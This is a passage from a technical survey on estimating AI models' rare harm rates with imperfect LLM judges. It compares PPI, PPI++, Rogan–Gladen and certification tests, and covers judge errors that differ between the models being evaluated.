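3. The two expected values add up to q + θ − q = θ.

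This method does not depend on the judge's TPR or FPR. The estimate is right on average even if the judge flags every output, decides by coin toss or makes most of its mistakes on one topic. But the second step requires the trusted labels to be correct and to come from a random sample of the same model's outputs. Any average error in the trusted labels biases the estimate by the same amount.

An unbiased estimate can still be imprecise. Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*, give the variance of PPI as

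q(1 − q)/n + [(1 − θ)FPR + θ(1 − TPR) − (q − θ)²]/m.

The first two terms in the square brackets add up to the share of outputs that the judge mislabels. When harm is rare and judge labels are plentiful, PPI therefore beats trusted labels alone only if the judge mislabels fewer outputs than are harmful. In the running example, the judge mislabels 1.09% of responses and only 1% are harmful, so PPI's standard error is 0.48 points, slightly worse than the 0.44 points from trusted labels alone.

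*PPI++* fixes this by giving the judge an adjustable weight λ (lambda):

θ̂ = (1/m) Σ Yⱼ + λ [ (1/n) Σ Ŷᵢ − (1/m) Σ Ŷⱼ ]

If λ is 0, the estimate uses only trusted labels. If λ is 1, it is ordinary PPI. The expression in square brackets has an expected value of zero, so the estimate stays unbiased for any λ that the tester chooses without using the trusted labels. The weight with the smallest variance is

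λ* = [n/(n + m)] × Jθ(1 − θ) / [q(1 − q)],

or about 0.45 in the example. With this weight, the variance is

[θ(1 − θ)/m] × [1 − ρ²n/(n + m)], where ρ² = J²θ(1 − θ) / [q(1 − q)].

The first factor is the variance from trusted labels alone, and ρ is the correlation between the judge's labels and the true ones. The standard error falls to 0.34 points. As Fiedler notes, λ* approaches zero as J approaches zero, so PPI++ relies almost entirely on the trusted labels when the judge is very poor, whereas the variance of the Rogan–Gladen estimate grows without limit.

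The formula also shows a limit on how much a judge can help. Even with unlimited judge labels, each trusted label is worth at most 1/(1 − ρ²) trusted labels used without the judge, or 1.7 in the example. Raising the judge's TPR from 90% to 100% would increase this to only 2.0, but cutting its FPR from 1% to 0.1% would increase it to 5.2.

Choosing which outputs get trusted labels can save more labels than changing the formula. A tester may check some groups of outputs at a higher rate than others, as long as selection within each group is random and the estimate is weighted to account for the different rates. In the example, the tester could check all 189 flagged responses, as Azarm and colleagues did, and spend the other 311 trusted labels on a random sample of the unflagged ones. The estimated harm rate would be the share of all responses that were flagged and confirmed harmful, plus the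 estimated share that were harmful but not flagged, with a standard error of about 0.20 points.

That figure is a little optimistic, because most samples of 311 unflagged responses would contain no missed harm and would give an estimate of about 0.9%. A single missed case in the sample would add 0.3 points. A confidence interval has to allow for missed cases even when the sample contains none.

### When is PPI++ worse than ignoring the judge?

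The best λ depends on quantities the tester doesn't know, so testers usually estimate it from the same small set of trusted labels they use for the correction. In large samples, using the labels twice makes no difference, and PPI++ is never worse than trusted labels alone. *No Free Lunch* (Mani, Xu and colleagues, 2026) calculates what happens in small samples.

They analyse a version that splits the trusted labels in half, estimates λ on each half and applies it to the other, then averages the two results. This version is unbiased. With m trusted labels and unlimited judge labels, its variance has four parts:

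variance = trusted labels alone − gain from the judge + cost of estimating λ + a term linking the two halves

The gain shrinks in proportion to 1/m, and the last two terms shrink in proportion to 1/m². With few trusted labels, those two terms can therefore exceed the gain. If the judge's labels are pure noise, the variance is always higher than with trusted labels alone, by a factor of 1 + 2/(m − 2).

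For Gaussian data, PPI++ helps only if the correlation between the judge's scores and the true scores is greater than 1/√(m/2 − 2). The correlation in the running example is 0.65, so by this rule about nine trusted labels would be enough. The rule is badly wrong for rare yes-or-no labels, although Mani and colleagues suggest it as a rule of thumb. Their exact formula gives the following results for the judge in the example.

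| Trusted labels | Harmful cases expected among them | Variance of PPI++ compared with trusted labels alone |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 | 92% higher |
| 317 | 3 | equal |
| 500 | 5 | 16% lower |
| 1,000 | 10 | 29% lower |
| 5,000 | 50 | 40% lower |

The best possible reduction is 42%. With 500 trusted labels, the tester achieves less than half of that reduction, because the estimate of λ depends on how often the judge flags harmful responses, and that rate is measured on only about five of them.

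Using all of the trusted labels both to choose λ and to calculate the estimate also biases the estimate. In the example, with 500 trusted labels, the formula of Mani and colleagues gives a bias of −0.09 percentage points, so PPI++ would report a harm rate of 0.91% on average instead of 1%. The usual confidence intervals are also too narrow, because the calculation treats λ as if the tester had known it in advance. Mani and colleagues tested this on a dataset of protein structures with predictions from AlphaFold, where the correlation was 0.81. With 20 trusted labels, the intervals contained the true value only 87% of the time, less often than intervals from the split version or from trusted labels alone.

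A tester who measures the same kind of harm repeatedly can avoid this problem by setting λ with trusted labels from an earlier round. The estimate is then unbiased even if the judge has changed since, though an outdated λ makes it somewhat less precise.

### Putting limits on the judge's error rates

Another approach is to ask which values of θ, TPR and FPR make the observed labels most probable. Let a be the number of harmful outputs in the trusted sample that the judge flags, b the number it misses, c the number of harmless outputs it flags and d the number it correctly leaves unflagged. Among the outputs with only judge labels, let u be flagged and v unflagged. The logarithm of the probability of these labels is, apart from a constant,

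a log(θ·TPR) + b log(θ(1 − TPR)) + c log((1 − θ)FPR) + d log((1 − θ)(1 − FPR)) + u log q + v log(1 − q),

where q = FPR + Jθ. The *maximum-likelihood* estimate is the set of values that makes this sum as large as possible. Chen and colleagues prove that in large samples it is exactly as precise as PPI++ with the best weight, and that no other regular estimator does better without further information about the judge.

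Shen, Balashankar and colleagues (2026), in *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges*, add limits on the TPR and FPR by searching only within ranges calculated from the trusted labels. By default, these ranges are 75% credible intervals that treat every value between 0 and 1 as equally likely before the trusted labels are taken into account. If the judge flags four of five harmful responses and six of 495 harmless ones, the search covers TPRs between 52% and 89% and FPRs between about 0.8% and 2.0%. The TPR range just misses the true value of 90%.

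Limits that exclude the truth introduce bias, but they also reduce variance. Shen and colleagues analyse the extreme case, in which the tester fixes both error rates at single values. If these are exactly right, the variance is

[θ(1 − θ)/m] / [1 + (n/m)ρ²],

which gives a standard error of 0.14 points in the running example, less than half that of PPI++. If they are wrong, the bias remains however much data the tester collects. At a harm rate of 1%, an error in the FPR causes 99 times as much bias as an equal error in the TPR. With the TPR fixed correctly, the example's formulas favour fixing the FPR as long as the chosen value is between about 0.7% and 1.3%. Outside that range, it is better to leave both rates free.

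Shen and colleagues compared their method with PPI++ and other estimators. On a dataset of toxic comments and on SafeRLHF, a dataset with safety labels for model responses, the limits reduced mean squared error by up to about 9%. They then grouped outputs by the judge's confidence and estimated separate error rates for each group, which reduced mean squared error by up to 23% on toxic comments and over 30% on SafeRLHF. The reductions were largest when there were few trusted labels. A 9% reduction is equivalent to having about 10% more trusted labels, and a 30% reduction to having about 43% more. The theory covers fixed values but not ranges calculated from the same trusted labels, so the evidence for the practical version comes from these experiments.

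### Which method should a tester use?

The table compares the methods in the running example, with 10,000 judge labels and 500 trusted labels. The standard errors use large-sample formulas, which are only rough with five harmful cases.

| Method | Trusted labels it requires | What must be true of the judge | Standard error (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trusted labels alone | Random sample of the model's outputs | Nothing | 0.44 |
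| Rogan–Gladen | Harmful and harmless outputs in any proportion | Same TPR and FPR on trusted and test outputs | 0.54 |
| PPI | Random sample | Nothing | 0.48 |
| PPI++ or maximum likelihood | Random sample | Nothing | 0.34, or about 0.41 for PPI++ after the cost of estimating λ |
| Likelihood with both error rates fixed | Random sample | The fixed rates are correct | 0.14 |

Chen and colleagues prove that in large samples PPI is more precise than Rogan–Gladen for any imperfect judge that does better than chance. In their simulations, PPI++ intervals were typically 35–55% narrower than PPI intervals. When the judge was right only 60% of the time, Rogan–Gladen intervals were about ten times as wide as PPI++ intervals.

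They found the same order on Chatbot Arena, where they estimated how often people preferred Claude Opus 4 to each of three other models. They used human votes on a random 10% of the comparisons as trusted labels and had GPT-4o-mini or GPT-5.2 judge the rest. On average, the 90% intervals were 27–30 points wide with PPI++, 35–44 with PPI and 76–96 with Rogan–Gladen. In some comparisons, intervals based on the judge's raw labels never contained the true preference rate. These tests provide little direct evidence about rare harms, since the preference rates were near 50% and the lowest rate in the simulations was 10%.

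Rogan–Gladen's one advantage, which Lee and colleagues emphasise, is that it remains valid when the trusted and test sets have different shares of harmful outputs, as long as the TPR and FPR are the same in both. Suppose that half of the trusted outputs are harmful. The judge from the example flags 45.5% of them, so its average error there is −4.5 points. PPI adds 4.5 points to the test set's flagged share of 1.89% and gives a harm rate of 6.4%, while Rogan–Gladen still gives 1%.

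Many trusted sets contain extra harmful examples because testers build them to study the judge's mistakes. But it is then hard to defend the assumption that the judge's error rates are the same on the trusted set as on ordinary responses. The harmless examples in such a set may be unusually easy to classify. If the judge wrongly flags 0.5% of them but 1% of ordinary harmless responses, the Rogan–Gladen estimate is about 1.6%. The assumption is also hard to defend when a tester reuses error rates measured on another model. For a single model, it is safer to draw a new random sample and use PPI++, or to use trusted labels alone if the sample contains only a few harmful cases.

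### Certifying that a harm rate is below a limit

Sometimes the tester only has to decide whether a model is safe enough. Feng, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Noisy but Valid*, treat this as a test between two hypotheses, where θ₀ is the highest acceptable rate:

H₀: θ ≥ θ₀ (the model fails)  
H₁: θ < θ₀ (the model passes)

The test starts from the hypothesis that the model is unsafe (H₀) and certifies the model only if the labels are strong evidence against H₀. The probability of certifying an unsafe model should be at most 5%.

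At a harm rate of exactly θ₀, the judge would flag a share q₀ = FPR + Jθ₀ of the outputs. The tester estimates q₀ from the trusted labels and then lowers it to allow for uncertainty:

threshold = q₀ − 1.645 √[ q₀(1 − q₀)/n + θ₀² TPR(1 − TPR)/m₁ + (1 − θ₀)² FPR(1 − FPR)/m₀ ]

The model passes if the judge flags less than this share. The three terms under the square root account for sampling error in the judge's labels and for errors in the estimated TPR and FPR.

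Suppose the limit is 2% and the model's true harm rate is 1%. With the judge from the example, q₀ is 2.78%. With 10,000 judge labels and 500 trusted labels, the threshold is about 1.89%, which is also the share of this model's responses that the judge is expected to flag, so the model passes only about half the time. With the 500 trusted labels alone, the tester would certify the model if at most four responses were harmful, and the model would pass 44% of the time, so the 10,000 judge labels add very little.

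If the tester knew the TPR and FPR exactly, the threshold would be 2.51% and the model would almost always pass. Feng and colleagues call this difference the "Oracle Gap". They prove that with many judge labels, a test with estimated error rates always fails safe models more often than one with known rates. Adding trusted labels narrows the gap, and so do reliable limits on the TPR and FPR from outside sources.

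Feng and colleagues tested the method on toxic comments, hate speech and SafeRLHF. All the tests they compared kept wrongful certifications to about 5%. Their test passed more safe models than a test using trusted labels alone when the judge was good, but fewer when the judge was weak. Tests based on PPI usually did better than theirs, though none matched the test with known error rates. They accept the weaker performance because their method gives the tester explicit estimates of the judge's TPR and FPR, which help in choosing a judge. For example, combining several prompts improved both rates on the toxic comments.

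The guarantee is weaker for rare harms. Feng and colleagues prove that the chance of a wrongful certification is at most 5% plus terms that shrink like 1/√n, 1/√m₁ and 1/√m₀. With five harmful trusted outputs (m₁ = 5), 1/√m₁ is about 0.45, so the bound guarantees very little. They acknowledge that their approximation may be inaccurate for rare failures and suggest exact binomial limits instead. Their main synthetic example uses a harm-rate limit of 25%, far above most harm rates that developers publish.

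### How Pinterest measures rare violations every day

At Pinterest, the first difficulty is finding enough violating items to measure. Existing safety models give each item a risk score sⱼ, and the system then draws items with a probability proportional to

wⱼ = Cⱼ(sⱼ + c),

where Cⱼ is the item's number of views and c is a small constant that gives even the lowest-scoring items some chance of selection. If pⱼ is the resulting probability of drawing item j, the estimated share of views that go to violating items is

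θ̂ = Σ (CⱼYⱼ/pⱼ) / Σ (Cⱼ/pⱼ),

with both sums over the sampled items. As in the importance sampling of Angell and colleagues, the weights undo the uneven selection, so a poor risk score makes the estimate less precise without biasing it in large samples.

Dobi and colleagues report that using the risk score increased the share of violating items in the sample by a factor of 6 to 11 over sampling by views alone. In a simulation with 10,000 labels, it narrowed the confidence interval by about 46%. But raising the score to the fourth power made the interval 2.9 times as wide as it was with the score itself, because a few items with very large weights dominated the estimate.

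This design removes the distortion from the sampling, but not the distortion from the judge. Suppose the true rate is 0.1%, the FPR is 0.1% and the TPR is 90%. The measured rate is

0.9 × 0.1% + 0.1% × 99.9% ≈ 0.19%,

which is 90% too high. If the TPR fell to 50%, the measured rate would still be 50% too high. If the FPR rose to 0.2%, the measured rate would be 190% too high. A change of a tenth of a percentage point in the FPR thus does more damage than a 40-point drop in the TPR.

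Even so, Pinterest normally reports the uncorrected rate and applies the Rogan–Gladen correction only when the estimated FPR reaches about a tenth of the measured rate. The correction would apply in the example above, where the FPR is more than half of the measured rate. When the FPR is exactly a tenth of the measured rate and the TPR is 90%, the false alarms and missed violations almost cancel, so the uncorrected rate is nearly right.

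If the FPR later doubled, that balance would be lost, and the measured rate would rise by about 10% with no change in what users saw. Pinterest typically sets up its metrics to detect weekly changes of 5% to 6.5%, so the increase would look like a real trend. Pinterest therefore also applies the correction when the measured difference between the judge and human reviewers approaches the smallest change the metric is meant to detect.

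Correcting the rate every day would require many trusted labels. Estimating an FPR of 0.1% with a standard error of 0.01 points takes about 100,000 labels on randomly sampled harmless items. Dobi and colleagues therefore plan their human checks around the number of harmless items, and prefer to monitor the judge when its FPR is small compared with the measured rate.

They also draw the items for these checks from the same weighted sample as the metric. If the judge makes more mistakes on widely viewed or high-risk items, an ordinary validation set would give the wrong error rates for a metric based on views. Weighting the checks the same way gives the average TPR and FPR across views, which the correction requires.

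False positives inflate the estimated rate of a rare harm, so Pinterest treats any unusual rise as suspect. When a rise triggers an alert, the judge relabels the same items, and policy specialists review the flagged items that most influence the estimate. If they confirm that the judge's errors caused the rise, Pinterest re-estimates its error rates, applies the Rogan–Gladen correction and recalculates the harm rates for the affected days.

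## What if label errors depend on the model being evaluated?

If a judge makes more mistakes on one model's outputs than on another's, its labels can rank the two models in the wrong order. Correcting a new model's estimated harm rate with error rates measured on an older model can then make the estimate worse. Researchers have documented both problems in judges of exam answers and software agents, but there is less evidence for harm labels. Collecting trusted labels on a fresh random sample of each model's outputs removes the bias, but when harm is rare, a typical judge reduces the number of trusted labels needed by at most half.

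### Shrinking a difference or reversing it

Epidemiologists call label errors *non-differential* when their rates are the same in every group being compared, and *differential* when they are not. For example, in a study of a drug's side effects, patients who fell ill may remember taking the drug more reliably than patients who stayed well. *Frozen Judges, Moving Agents* (Li, 2026) traces the distinction to a 1954 paper by Bross and a 1977 paper by Copeland and colleagues, and applies it to judges, treating the evaluated models as the groups.

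Suppose a tester compares an old model (o) with a new one (n). If the judge treated both alike, it would flag a share FPRₒ + Jₒθₙ of the new model's outputs. Let D be the extra share that it flags because its error rates have changed:

D = (TPRₙ − TPRₒ)θₙ + (FPRₙ − FPRₒ)(1 − θₙ)

The difference between the two flagged shares is then

qₙ − qₒ = Jₒ(θₙ − θₒ) + D.

With non-differential error, D is zero. The judge shrinks the true difference by multiplying it by J, but keeps its direction as long as J is positive. In the running example, when the true rate fell from 2% to 1%, the flagged share fell from 2.78% to 1.89%.

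If the judge's FPR is 1% on the old model but 2% on the new one, D is 0.99 percentage points. This outweighs the expected fall of 0.89 points, so the flagged share rises from 2.78% to 2.88%, and the new model looks slightly worse even though it is half as harmful. When harm is rare, a change in the TPR affects the flagged share much less than an equal change in the FPR, because the formula multiplies the change in TPR by θₙ. If the true rate had instead doubled from 1% to 2%, the TPR would have to fall from 90% to about 45% to hide the increase.

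A judge can have differential error even if it treats similar outputs alike. Suppose it catches 90% of blatant harms and 40% of subtle ones, whichever model produces them. If nine-tenths of the old model's harms are blatant, the judge's TPR on that model is 85%. If safety training removes mostly blatant harms, so that nine-tenths of the new model's harms are subtle, the TPR falls to 45%. Li distinguishes this effect, which comes from the mix of harms, from errors that depend on the model itself. Both distort the comparison because only the overall TPR and FPR enter the formula.

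Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024) prove in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier* that a judge can even reverse an entire ranking. Their example uses yes-or-no questions, with the judge's own answers as the answer key. Suppose the judge gets 80% of them right, and two stronger models answer correctly wherever the judge does. A model with 85% accuracy disagrees with the judge on only 5% of questions, so it scores 95%. A model with 95% accuracy disagrees on 15% and scores 85%, because each additional correct answer contradicts the judge and lowers the score.

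Even a highly accurate judge can rank two models in the wrong order if its errors depend on the model. Dorner and colleagues show that if a judge labels a share r of a model's outputs correctly, its estimate of that model's harm rate can be too high or too low by as much as 1 − r. Without further assumptions, it can therefore reliably order only models whose harm rates differ by more than 2(1 − r). The judge in the running example labels 98.9% of outputs correctly. A judge with that accuracy on each of two models could still misorder them if their harm rates differed by less than about 2.2 percentage points, which is larger than many models' harm rates.

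### Reusing the old model's calibration

A tester who has already measured a judge's TPR and FPR on the old model may want to reuse them in the Rogan–Gladen correction for the new one. The corrected estimate is then

(qₙ − FPRₒ)/Jₒ = (Jₒθₙ + D)/Jₒ = θₙ + D/Jₒ.

By the definition of D, the judge flags a share qₙ = FPRₒ + Jₒθₙ + D of the new model's outputs. Reusing the old model's correction undoes the shrinking of the difference between the true rates, but it also enlarges D by dividing it by Jₒ. If the two models have nearly the same true rate, there is little shrinking to undo, and the reused correction makes the comparison worse.

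Suppose the new model's true rate is 1% and the judge's FPR falls from 1% on the old model to 0.5% on the new one. The judge flags

0.9 × 1% + 0.5% × 99% = 1.395%

of the new model's outputs, and the corrected estimate is (1.395% − 1%)/0.89 = 0.44%, less than half the truth. The table gives this case and three others. The old model's true rate is 2%, and the judge has a TPR of 90% and an FPR of 1% on it.

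| Judge's error rates on the new model | Flagged share | Estimate with the old model's error rates | True rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 1.89% | 1.00% | 1% |
| FPR 0.5% | 1.40% | 0.44% | 1% |
| FPR 2% | 2.88% | 2.11% | 1% |
| TPR 45% | 1.44% | 0.49% | 1% |

Reusing the correction can also make a wrong answer look precise. Both corrected rates subtract the same FPR, so it cancels when the tester takes their difference. This removes the largest source of uncertainty in a rare harm rate. Suppose both models have a true harm rate of 1%, but the judge's FPR is 0.5% on the new one. With 10,000 responses from each model and 500 trusted labels from the old one, the tester would typically report that harm had fallen by 0.56 points, with a 95% interval from about 0.1 to 1.0, which excludes the true difference of zero.

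Switching to PPI++ doesn't solve the problem if the trusted labels still come from the old model. Fiedler shows that PPI++ is then unbiased only with a weight of 1/J, even when the error rates are the same for both models. With that weight, its formula becomes the Rogan–Gladen formula.

Fiedler simulated comparisons between two models whose true accuracies differed by five points. The judge's J was 0.3 on the first model, and Fiedler varied its J on the second from 0.3 to 0.6. The bias of the shared correction grew with the gap between the two J values. At a gap of 0.3, the corrected comparison was further from the truth than the raw one, and its intervals contained the truth less often. PPI++ with trusted labels from each model kept close to 95% coverage throughout. In a second set of simulations, Fiedler fixed the gap at only 0.05, and the shared correction did worse as the judge's overall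 J fell.

The effect was larger on real data. Fiedler compared Google's Gemma 3 12B with Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 7B on MMLU-Pro, a set of difficult multiple-choice questions. The judges saw each model's reasoning without its final answer and decided whether it led to the correct answer. Gemma 3 was 4.8 percentage points better on biology. The table gives each method's estimate of that lead, with 95% intervals.

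| Method | Judge: Mistral Large | Judge: Gemma 4 31B |
|---|---|---|
| Raw judge labels | −12.7 (−17.3 to −7.9) | −11.5 (−16.5 to −6.3) |
| Rogan–Gladen, error rates from Qwen only | −33.0 (−49.3 to −19.4) | −21.8 (−34.1 to −11.7) |
| Rogan–Gladen, each model's own error rates | −0.2 (−63.5 to +52.8) | −6.6 (−64.1 to +34.6) |
| PPI++, trusted labels from both models | +14.9 (+5.9 to +23.7) | +13.7 (+4.2 to +22.4) |

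The raw labels already ranked the wrong model higher, and the reused correction roughly doubled or tripled the apparent gap. Mistral Large had marked about 99% of Qwen's correct answers as correct, but only 75% of Gemma 3's. At those rates, the predicted error, D/J, is an understatement of Gemma 3's accuracy by about 46 points. The correction actually understated it by 52.

PPI++ got the direction right with the same total number of trusted labels as the reused correction, but it overstated the lead. When Fiedler doubled the number of trusted labels, both intervals lay entirely above the true value. PPI++ relies mainly on trusted labels when the judges are this weak, and the trusted labels for all of these estimates came from one random third of the questions. The overstatement could therefore have occurred because that third was unrepresentative.

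Fiedler recommends reporting the difference in J between the two models with a confidence interval, and treating an interval that excludes zero as a strong warning. An interval that includes zero does not mean reuse is safe. On mathematics questions, the intervals included zero and the two models' accuracies differed by only 0.3 points, but reusing the corrections put Gemma 3 significantly behind, by 8.9 points with one judge and 5.7 with the other.

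For rare harms, the difference in J is an even less reliable warning sign. When the FPR in the running example falls from 1% to 0.5%, J rises from 0.89 to 0.895, but the corrected harm rate is off by more than half. A tester should compare the FPRs directly, but distinguishing 1% from 0.5% with 80% power takes about 4,700 trusted labels on harmless outputs from each model. With that many trusted labels from the new model, the tester could estimate its harm rate to within about 0.3 percentage points without using the old calibration.

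### Better agents, more convincing failures

Li studied how much differential error matters when a developer compares a new version of an AI agent with the previous one. The main data come from SWE-bench Verified, where agents try to fix real problems in open-source software and automated tests check whether each fix works. Li used 35 public sets of results from the same agent program, mini-SWE-agent, run with different models and settings. Li chose 250 problems and 20 pairs of successive versions in advance. GPT-5 mini, GPT-6 Sol and Gemini 3.5 Flash judged the fixes without running them. A fourth judge, Claude Opus 5.5, became unavailable partway through, so Li reports its results separately.

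Li tested three judges on 20 pairs each and found a detectable differential error in 32 of the 60 comparisons (53%). The rate was about 1% in simulations of judges whose errors depended only on the problem and on whether the fix worked. Depending on the agent, Gemini 3.5 Flash accepted between 7.5% and 95% of failed fixes when acting as a judge, and GPT-6 Sol accepted between 2% and 69%.

This false acceptance rose with the agent's ability. On the same problems, the judges accepted failed fixes from the better half of the agents 21 to 26 points more often than those from the weaker half. The rank correlation between an agent's success rate and how often the judges accepted its failed fixes averaged 0.82. Li later repeated the analysis on the same problems with eight configurations of another agent program, OpenHands, and found a correlation of 0.94.

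The cause remains unknown. The judges in the main analysis never saw the agents' messages, so more persuasive messages from stronger agents can't explain it. In a randomised test, Li added each agent's closing message to the judge's input, and average false acceptance changed by between −1.5 and +0.6 points, with no significant increase for any judge.

The errors affected decisions less than the error rates suggest. In 8 of the 60 comparisons, the judge's labels showed a significant improvement where the software tests were inconclusive, and in 3 they missed an improvement that the tests detected. No judge reported a significant change in the opposite direction from a significant test result. Li's simulated judges without differential error disagreed with the tests more often, in about a third of comparisons. Real judges exaggerated the lead of better agents, which partly offset the usual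 shrinking of that lead.

When two versions of an agent perform about equally well, that exaggeration can make one look better than the other. When the developers of one agent changed its program and settings but kept the model Claude Sonnet 4.5, its measured success rate fell by 0.4 points. The rate rose by 8.0 points according to GPT-5 mini's judgments and by 9.6 points according to GPT-6 Sol's, and both intervals excluded zero.

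Reusing the old version's error rates raised the average error in a comparison from 3.8 to 19.5 points, and the correction made the estimate worse in 59 of 60 cases. The judges' J values were typically between 0.19 and 0.38, so dividing by J multiplied both the differential error and the sampling noise by about three to five. Noise alone does not explain the increase, because the same correction raised the error by a factor of only 1.5 to 1.7 in the simulations without differential error, compared with 5.2 in the real data. The increase also depended on the judge. For Claude Opus 5.5, the average error rose only from 3.5 to 5.2 points on the part of the data it finished.

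Li found that GPT-6 Sol's labels reversed the ranking of two models on the retail tasks in τ-bench, a test of customer-service agents. GPT-4o succeeded 9 points less often than Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but the labels put GPT-4o 17.8 points ahead. The written policy told agents not to call a tool and reply to the customer in the same turn. Claude did this constantly and GPT-4o rarely, and nearly a third of GPT-6 Sol's explanations for rejecting Claude's successful conversations cited the rule. The benchmark's scoring checks only the final state of the database, so GPT-6 Sol was applying a stricter standard, and its measured error differed between the agents because Claude broke the rule more often. A harm judge could make the same kind of error if its instructions included a rule that the tester's definition of harm left out.

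Li's study is observational, and the successive versions differ in several ways at once, so it can't show that greater ability causes more false acceptance. The analysis plan, code and judge outputs are not public, so outsiders can't confirm what Li fixed in advance. The software tests are also sometimes wrong. GPT-5.5, given the official solution, reviewed a sample of fixes that had failed the tests but that most judges had accepted, and it disagreed with the test results on 23% of them. These disagreements were no more common for strong agents than for weak ones, but the planned human review has not yet happened.

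Most importantly for harm rates, both Fiedler and Li measured task success rather than harm. A failed fix that is mistaken for a working one resembles a harmful output that is mistaken for a harmless one, so a more capable model's harmful outputs might also be harder to detect, but neither study tested this. Their judges were also far less accurate than the one in the running example, and the relative weight of the two kinds of error is very different at success rates near 50% or 70% than at a harm rate near 1%.

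### Do harm judges treat models differently?

Few studies directly measure a harm judge's error rate separately for each model. Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026), in *AI Security Leaderboard*, checked an automated harm judge against 600 human labels. In their preliminary figures, the judge missed 31.5% of one model's harmful responses and 24.5% of another's, with overlapping confidence intervals. They conclude that the judge's errors do not affect their comparisons between models, but the sample is too small to show whether the miss rates differ.

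The combination of judges in *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (2026) missed 16.4% of harmful responses. It also wrongly flagged 37.9% of safe ones, partly because the developers chose to keep misses low. Subtracting both error rates from 1 gives a J of about 0.46, so even if the error rates were the same for every model, they would shrink the measured difference between two models' harm rates by more than half. The benchmark compares each system with a fixed reference to cancel some of the shared error, but its documentation says that errors may vary between systems and may not cancel.

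Changing a harm judge's instructions gives indirect evidence about whether its errors depend on the model being evaluated. Zhang (2026), in *How Sensitive Are Safety Benchmarks to Judge Configuration Choices?*, gave the same judge 12 versions of its instructions and found that the measured harm rate varied by as much as 24.2 points. In at least 3 of 15 pairs of models, the wording also changed which model had the higher measured rate. If error were non-differential and J were positive, each pair's order would stay the same under every wording, apart from sampling noise, so some versions probably changed the judge's treatment of some models more than others.

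Label errors could depend on the model being evaluated if the judge is sensitive to style. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of problems in safety evaluation, describes how formatting such as bullet points can dominate a judge's decision even when the content is the same. If one model formats its refusals like instructions and another refuses in a single sentence, a judge that responds to formatting will have different false positive rates on the two.

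Judges may also favour their own outputs, which is called *self-preference*. *A Statistical Framework for Auditing Behavioral Dependence and Induced Bias* (2026) cites evidence that judges prefer familiar text and favour related models, including those from the same family and those trained on the judge's outputs. This matters when a developer's model judges its successors in a safety test, or when each model judges itself, as in Anthropic's ExploitGym test.

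Self-preference is difficult to measure because a judge that finds less harm in its own family's outputs may be biased, or those outputs may be safer. *Beyond the Surface* (2025) notes that a simple difference in scores doesn't distinguish between these explanations. It proposes comparing the judge's scores for its own responses with trusted judgments of the same responses. The equivalent for a harm judge is to measure its TPR and FPR separately on outputs from its own family and from other models.

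The available checks have found no clear sign that errors in harm labels depend on the model being evaluated. *CAREBench* (2026), a test of child safety, calculated each model's failure rate under each of three judges and found no strong pattern of judges being lenient towards their own family. In *MHSafeEval* (2026), a test of mental-health conversations, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite rechecked labels from GPT-4o-mini. The two judges agreed on 60% of replies from GPT-3.5 and 62% of replies from Gemini 2.5, so agreement depended little on family. This second check is weak evidence because agreement rates do not show which judge was wrong or in which direction, and disagreement on about 40% of replies leaves room for large errors.

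Li's results on task success are mixed too. Of 14 tests of whether judges of web agents treated their own model family differently, three were nominally significant. A Claude judge accepted more of Claude's failures and a Qwen judge accepted more of Qwen's successes, but a Llama judge accepted fewer of Llama's failures. Self-preference may exist without being the main reason error rates differ between models, so choosing a judge from an unrelated family does not make those rates equal.

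### Why a small ε does not cover these errors

The share of outputs that a judge mislabels (1.09% in the running example) depends on both the judge and the model being evaluated. If a tester treats these mistakes as contamination and reports the flagged share plus or minus ε, with ε set to the mislabeled share measured on one model, that limit can fail completely on the next model.

Suppose the new model starts many of its refusals by repeating the harmful request, and the judge mistakes the repetition for compliance. If such refusals make up 5% of responses and the judge flags all of them, the flagged share is about 6.8% when the true rate is 1%. A tester who kept the old limit of 1.09% on ε would report a harm rate between about 5.7% and 7.9%. The true ε is now about 6%, and an interval that allows for it runs from about 0.8% to 12.9%, which contains the true rate but is too wide to be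 useful.

Contamination models assume that most of the data are sound and a small fraction is corrupted. But a fixed judge labels every output, and it can repeat the same mistake on every output of one kind. Its errors also tend to be of one type, either missed harms or false alarms. *Jev-as-a-Reward* (2026) compared a harm judge with human labels and found that all 30 of the judge's confident errors on one test set were missed harms.

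Huber's model fits badly because it assumes that corruption occurs regardless of an output's content. Robust estimators such as median-of-means don't help either. If 5% of responses trigger the same false alarm, every large block of responses contains about the same share of false flags, so taking the median across blocks doesn't remove the error. Running the judge again on the same responses mostly reproduces it.

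Testers often check whether a judge has changed by having it relabel a fixed set of old outputs. Li notes that this check can't detect errors caused by a new model's outputs, because the set doesn't include them. The judge can pass with identical labels while its error rate on the new model is several times higher.

### How many trusted labels can a judge save?

The reliable remedy is to draw a random sample of outputs from each model and give them trusted labels. PPI and PPI++ then remain unbiased even if the judge's errors differ between models, because the tester measures the judge's average error on each model separately. The judge can reduce the number of trusted labels required, but Dorner and colleagues prove a limit on how much.

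PPI++ can multiply the effective number of trusted labels by at most 1/(1 − ρ²), where ρ is the judge's correlation with the truth. Dorner and colleagues prove that this limit applies to every unbiased estimator that treats the prompts as interchangeable and uses only yes-or-no labels from random samples. They then consider a judge that is right at least half the time, but no more often than the evaluated model succeeds. For such a judge, ρ² is at most 0.5, so it can at most double the effective number of trusted labels.

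They present this as a limit on judging frontier models, which may be more capable than the judge. It applies to rare harms for a different reason. In a safety test, the model "succeeds" whenever its output is harmless, so a model with a harm rate of 1% succeeds 99% of the time, however capable it is. The condition then says that the judge mislabels at least as many outputs as are harmful:

(1 − θ)FPR + θ(1 − TPR) ≥ θ, which simplifies to (1 − θ)FPR ≥ θ × TPR.

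This condition means that at least half of the judge's flags are false. The judge in the running example meets it, and its factor of 1.7 is below the limit of two. A judge can exceed that limit only if most of its flags are correct, which becomes more difficult as harm becomes rarer. For PPI++, Dorner and colleagues also show that the limit rises to four if the judge makes half as many mistakes as the model.

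In their experiments with exam questions and chat responses, yes-or-no judge labels gained more than a factor of two only when leading models judged a much weaker one, Llama 2 7B. They list several ways around the limit, including tasks that are much easier to judge than to do and specialised judges trained on plentiful data. Sampling some groups of outputs more heavily can also help, but in their tests the gain was rarely more than a factor of two over the same sampling without a judge.

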